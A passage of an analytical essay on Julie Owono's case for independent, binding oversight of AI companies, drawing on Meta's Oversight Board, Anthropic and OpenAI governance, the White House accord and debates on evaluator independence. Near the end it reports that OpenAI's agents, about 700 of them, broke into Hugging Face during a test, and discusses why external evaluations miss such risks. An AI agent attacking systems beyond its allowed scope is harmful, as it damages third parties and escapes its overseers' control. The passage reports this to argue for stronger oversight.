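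Owono admits that relying on a single funder makes the Board vulnerable. She also thinks it has too many lawyers and too few members from outside North America and Europe. She would like the Board to present its annual report directly to Meta's directors, make the report available to shareholders, and tell people who contribute to a case what happened to the recommendations. These changes would put more pressure on Meta but would not oblige it to do anything.

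### Meta's retreat and AI moderation

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, let users add notes to posts instead, and loosen its rules on hateful speech, arguing that it had been removing too much legitimate speech by mistake. Owono denounced this as a retreat from moderation and warned that it would ultimately lead to more censorship. She does not explain how in her 2026 article, but her experience in Cameroon suggests that a government could use hate speech left online as an excuse to block the whole platform.

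A Board member can't easily dismiss Meta's complaint about mistakes, because the Board has spent years finding wrongful removals. Part of the Board's objection was that Meta had acted hastily, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Meta later asked the Board's opinion on extending the user notes to other countries. But it had changed the rules without the Board's consent and can do so again, which leaves little of the predictability Owono hoped for.

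Meta has also given AI a larger role. It told the Board in the Taiwan case that since that January it had made wider use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as an extra layer of review. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems, which it had tested with the aim of making enforcement more accurate.

Owono accepts that AI can keep up with billions of posts a day, but she doubts that it understands culture, humour and legitimate political criticism, especially in languages with little training data. She had earlier objected, in an op-ed excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Let's fix Facebook's content issues* (2021), that the people deciding on moderation were mostly North American and European elites who knew little about other places. AI trained mainly on those regions' languages could reproduce the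 same bias.

The best evidence of unequal treatment comes from a review of Facebook's moderation during the May 2021 conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Meta commissioned the review from the advisory firm Business for Social Responsibility on the Board's recommendation. The firm found that the moderation appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, largely because Meta lacked language resources and gave moderators poor guidance. Weak language skills also led Meta to leave antisemitic posts up. Meta said it would hire more moderators who knew the relevant dialects, and it introduced software to detect violations in Hebrew.

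That review is several years old, however, and human reviewers were part of the problem. In the Taiwan case, software that was not a language model made the first mistake, and a human then repeated it. A model that processed the whole caption might have detected the anti-scam hotline. Newer AI may therefore reduce errors even in languages where Owono expects it to do badly.

Outsiders can't check this for most languages. Meta says one new model caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had found, but that figure doesn't show how many innocent posts its systems remove, or in which languages. The Board asked Meta to publish data on how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement, but Meta did not provide it. The DSA requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language, so Meta must report it for Maltese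 but not for Swahili.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Owono argues that AI companies are now repeating this history. She writes that the 2023–25 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place, and that this commitment "virtually disappeared" in the February 2026 revision. She quotes the company's chief scientist, who said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

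She treats this as a company failing to follow its own principles, but the company's reason deserves more attention than she gives it. If a careful developer stops and its rivals do not, the public may get the rivals' models first. The argument is serious, but it also counts against relying on self-governance at all, since every company can say the same about the others. An oversight board for Anthropic alone could force the company to keep its promise, but stopping its competitors from going ahead would take a rule that binds all of them.

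The policy still includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but Anthropic wrote that threshold too and can revise it.

Her OpenAI example is weaker. She writes that the company's Safety and Security Committee, whose decisions are not public, did not stop OpenAI from adding mental health capabilities to its main chatbot. Former employees and others had urged caution over privacy and the medical implications. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. The committee may have approved these features for good reasons, demanded changes first, or never considered them. The secrecy supports Owono's complaint that outsiders cannot tell what the committee did, but it does not show that the committee failed.

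### The law behind the companies

Some critics think this approach starts from a mistaken premise. Rachel Griffin (2023), in *Public and Private Power in Social Media Governance*, argues that state regulation gives companies their power. Governments decide whether a platform may buy its rivals, what data it may collect for advertising, and whether it is liable for what its users post. Facebook's rules matter to billions of people partly because of these decisions.

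Griffin thinks that bringing civil society into platform governance leaves these foundations unchanged and tends to favour groups that already have influence. Holding platforms to the rule of law, as if they were states, means implicitly accepting their size as long as they follow fair procedures. She would rather restrict surveillance advertising, reduce market concentration and provide public-service alternatives.

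Owono invites civil society to take part and describes platforms in terms used for the state, such as separation of powers and case law. Griffin criticises both practices. Mills (2024) also objects that analogies with public law have dominated the debate over social media, and finds that they have had limited success.

Owono can answer part of this criticism, because in 2023 she described the Board as a complement to other efforts, not a substitute for them, which leaves room for competition law and limits on advertising. She could also reply that Griffin's reforms need a government that acts for the public. In Cameroon, a public-service social network might well belong to the same state that cut off the internet in 2017. People there may be helped more by the Board's flawed appeals process than by a structural reform that is unlikely to happen.

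She has no such answer on the platforms' business model. In the 2022 interview she said, speaking personally, that it was exhausting to react to one post after another, and that people should instead ask whether a company has safeguards against the harm its business model may do. The Board cannot start that inquiry on its own. When it asked about the news feed in the Trump case, Facebook declined to answer, and the Board could not compel it to.

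## Independent oversight of AI: her alternative to relying on governments or companies

Owono wants an outside body to oversee AI, with more power than the Oversight Board had in the Trump case and a mandate to examine how a product works as well as what people post on it. The idea came partly from meetings in which nobody had the power to order anything.

### What the round tables achieved

Owono said the 2018 round table on Cameroon worked because people who had misunderstood each other finally met. She recalled in the Technology Policy Institute interview that she had also told the companies to tour the world explaining their rules and to advertise in newspapers.

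Her claim that Cameroon had no incident afterwards dates from June 2022, so it covers about four years. The 2025 presidential election was a harder test, because a government has most to gain from blocking the internet around a disputed vote. Junior Ngombe's arrest suggests that an open connection may also be worth little if the state arrests people who speak on the platforms it leaves online.

Owono also saw Nigeria's 2021 ban on Twitter as mainly a misunderstanding, and noted that the government restored access after meeting the company. That is a generous reading, because the ban came within days of Twitter deleting a post by Nigeria's president. Her Stanford lab held a round table on the ban. She objected to governments and companies settling such matters in private, and wanted civil society and outside experts to take part.

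She admitted that some governments are "quasi-impossible to negotiate" with. In those countries, she wants companies to tell users about the orders they receive and teach them how to get around a block, much as public campaigns taught people about COVID. This is a reasonable plan for a company with no staff in the country, but if the company has a local representative, as Turkey requires, that person could be imprisoned.

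### From posts to products

People at a round table can discuss a product's design, which usually isn't possible in an appeal against a deleted post. Owono complained in the same interview that people think about what could go wrong with a technology only after it has gone wrong. She still wanted moderators to decide individual cases, but under clear rules and in a company that had checked whether its business model would harm users.

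That approach suits AI better than reviewing one output at a time. A developer's training choices affect every conversation its chatbot has, so correcting one bad answer may leave the cause in place. Some harms also produce nothing to appeal against. If a company trains a chatbot to keep lonely people talking, its users may never realise they have a complaint. A reviewer would need to know what the company trained the model to do, what it tested before launch, and who could have stopped the launch.

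### The seven recommendations

In a March 2026 article in Just Security, Owono calls for a layer of oversight between governments and companies, which she describes as a "third way". Its boards, labs, watchdogs and user councils would work together as "counterweights to state and corporate power", but she does not say how they would divide the work or who would prevail if they disagreed. A sensible division might be for labs to test models, watchdogs and user councils to report harm, and a board to decide what the company must do. The seven recommendations that follow are mostly about the board.

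She first asks companies to set up an outside body whose decisions bind them. An AI developer would have to specify which decisions the body could make, which might include restoring a suspended user's account, changing a safeguard or delaying a new model. Owono leaves this open, but it matters because delaying a model could cost its developer a great deal of money, unlike restoring a post, which costs Meta almost nothing.

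The abstract of her talk at the Oxford Martin School describes the Oversight Board as the only outside body that can issue binding decisions for a technology company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes fairly close. The directors it appoints now hold a majority on the company's board, according to Yoshino and Lemos (2026) in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. But Yoshino and Lemos, both members of Meta's Oversight Board, object that the trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override it.

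Her second recommendation is that the company should not appoint its overseers, because "self-selected accountability is a contradiction in terms." She wants open nominations from around the world, with the body itself choosing its members, so that a developer could not pick friendly experts. However, she does not explain who would choose the first members, before the body has anyone to do it. When Meta faced this problem, it chose them itself. Yoshino and Lemos would add fixed, staggered terms and allow a member's removal only for cause, which would at least make later interference harder.

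Third, the body should act before harm spreads. Owono calls oversight that only responds to individual cases "structurally too slow for AI". This is also a criticism of the Oversight Board, which needs a case or a request from Meta before it can act, so her blueprint departs from the Board's design. A developer would have to show the body its plans and unreleased models, and consider guidance about products it has not yet sold.

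Her fourth recommendation, on diversity, covers professions as well as regions. She wants engineers, behavioural scientists, public health specialists and people whom platforms have harmed to sit beside the lawyers. She would also like to include AI annotators, who label the data used to train models. These groups do not yet work together much. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared four recent open letters on AI governance and found that all of them treated independent oversight as essential, but that few people had signed more than one. One letter had 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. Another, on human rights, had 84 signatories, mostly from outside the rich countries.

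The fifth is diversified funding, so that no developer can disable its overseer by withdrawing money. The sixth is publishing decisions and what the company did about them, in plain wording and several languages. This is harder for AI than for social media posts, because a full account of how a model helped someone attack a network could help the next attacker. The developer would have to let the oversight body, rather than its own lawyers, decide what was too dangerous to publish.

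Finally, Owono wants companies to treat the body's findings as material information, which investors need to value a company. A developer would report an unresolved safety finding to shareholders alongside its other business risks. She cites a study of 52 US-listed companies by the TechForward Investors initiative, in which companies with formal accountability structures had steadier share prices. Well-run companies may be more likely to have both, so the study does not show that the structures made prices steadier. The recommendation would also matter less for a private company with a few committed investors.

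### The 2026 series and her colleagues on the Board

Owono's *The AI Governance Momentum* (28 September 2026) introduced a series on what a "meaningful, multistakeholder, and globally relevant" accountability mechanism for AI should look like. The series covers what should happen when the risks of AI materialise, according to Just Security's *Accountability* page.

Two of her colleagues on the Oversight Board have made related arguments. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel criticised the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour as being about "vibes, not rights". Yoshino and Lemos, citing her, add that the document has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users. A user who thinks Claude has treated them unfairly can quote the constitution, but has no outside body to appeal to. In *Tying Tech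 to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) also drew on her experience of the Board to assess what effective oversight of frontier AI would require.

Nossel's criticism supports Owono's first recommendation, though Nossel starts from users' rights and Owono from companies that abandon their promises. Solving either problem requires someone outside the company who can hold it to its own rules.

Developers now invite outside experts to test their models. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Evelyn Aswad (2026), a co-chair of the Board, asks whether Anthropic's approach to these evaluations will create meaningful oversight. By Owono's standard, evaluation alone would not be enough, because even if an evaluator discovers that a model is dangerous and publishes the finding, the company still decides whether to release it.

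All three women belong to the Oversight Board, which would gain influence if AI companies copied it. Bell (2026) reported in July, in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, that the Board was trying to extend its influence beyond Meta.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day after Owono's article appeared, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the accord is a set of voluntary commitments and that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external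 auditor* (December 2026).

The following comparison of the accord with Owono's criteria is the author's, not hers. The accord does badly on binding power and appointment because the commitments are voluntary and each company hires its own auditor. She calls an internal safety team "a start". The timetable is also odd, since the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. A company that pays its auditor may be able to replace one whose reports it dislikes. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors follow public standards, and a regulator can punish them.

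How well the accord provides for early action and publication depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and disclose. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a network of evaluation organisations, offers a useful standard for their contracts. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for each developer to use several evaluators and let them disclose where they disagree. A company-hired auditor could meet all of these conditions but would still fall short of Owono's, because she does not want the company to choose its overseer.

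The accord is weakest on participation. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a few executives and officials are making such decisions in backroom meetings, without political accountability. The accord, between American companies and the American president, also gives no obvious role to the users "from Quito to Dhaka" whom Owono wants to include. Two days after the signing, the Oversight Board addressed an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

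### Who would make a company accept it

Owono addresses her recommendations to technology companies, asking them to take "proactive steps", but it is not clear why they would. Meta created the Oversight Board after years of scandal, when Facebook was in crisis and people did not trust it to protect users' rights, as Aswad, Carozza and colleagues recall in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* A developer with growing sales and no such crisis has little reason to let outsiders delay its models, especially if its rivals would keep releasing theirs.

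Legislators have begun to press for independent oversight. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the act would also create a market for independent verification.

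The Illinois and EU rules fall well short of creating a body that can overrule a developer. But they show that a government can require outside review without deciding the verdict, which addresses part of Owono's fear of state control. The danger would return if officials could decide who qualifies as an auditor and used that power to exclude their critics.

Owono treats independent oversight as a complement to law. She described the Board this way in 2023, and her 2026 article accepts that states will punish companies that defy legal orders, provided the sanctions are lawful, necessary and proportionate. She also wants regulators to be able to use the oversight body's published findings. Yoshino and Lemos are more explicit, calling legislation "necessary, but insufficient" because it sets the baseline but can't keep up with the technology. Yet Owono gives legislators no part in creating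 the body. Unless they require one, it will exist only where a company wants it, which makes it hard to distinguish from self-governance.

### Whether an industry fund buys independence

Owono suggests paying for oversight through an industry-wide public interest fund, similar to the universal service funds that helped expand internet access. She argues that companies whose products cause job losses, psychological harm or violence against women should help pay to limit the damage.

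A common fund would fix the Oversight Board's dependence on one company, which can decide to stop contributing. But AI developers share an interest in avoiding strict review, so if contributions were voluntary, the largest few could threaten to stop contributing together. The American universal service fund avoids this because telecom companies are legally required to pay into it, so her funding model also seems to need the state.

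Developers can also put pressure on evaluators through access to their models, which evaluators need for testing however well funded they are. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, proposes that any agreement should tie several years of funding to model access, including access to systems that the company uses only internally.

Money from outside the industry may not be neutral either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have close ties to AI companies through wealthy donors, charitable foundations and staff who move between the two. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he finds gaps in the forum's conflict-of-interest rules. By his reading, the employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and the rules cannot stop an evaluator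 from softening a report in the hope of being invited back by the company.

These are good reasons for stricter rules, but ties and loopholes do not prove that an evaluation was dishonest. One of Bak-Coleman's examples of the revolving door involves METR, an evaluator that has published findings no developer would want. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Still, the academic labs in Owono's plan would face the same temptations, because they would depend on developers for access and lose researchers to them.

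### Whether a review board can judge dangerous capabilities

The Oversight Board rules on a post that already exists and that every member can read. A dangerous capability may stay hidden until somebody tests for it. Brundage (2026) and his co-authors warn that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. The methods are also falling behind the technology, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

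External tests can also come too late. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test of OpenAI's agents, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a check on the final version of a model could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Severe risks may appear while a company is still using a model only internally. Many also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not cover. Apollo therefore wants evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has a stake in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

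Yoshino and Lemos accept that content moderation differs from AI governance, but they consider many of the principles for restraining private power "eminently portable". This is plausible for appointments, secure funding and published reasons, and for disputes about what a chatbot may say, which resemble the Board's usual cases. But a panel of lawyers and journalists cannot tell from a company's documents whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon.

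Such a panel would have to rely on technical evaluators, who need a body that can act on their findings. The Council on Foreign Relations article similarly suggests pairing an institution with national security expertise, such as RAND, with a civil rights group, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, for the evaluations themselves. Owono's mixture of boards and labs could include this arrangement, but she would still have to say how quickly the board must rule and whether the developer must wait for the ruling. The Oversight Board normally has 90 days to decide a case, and a developer could make the ruling pointless by releasing its model in the meantime.
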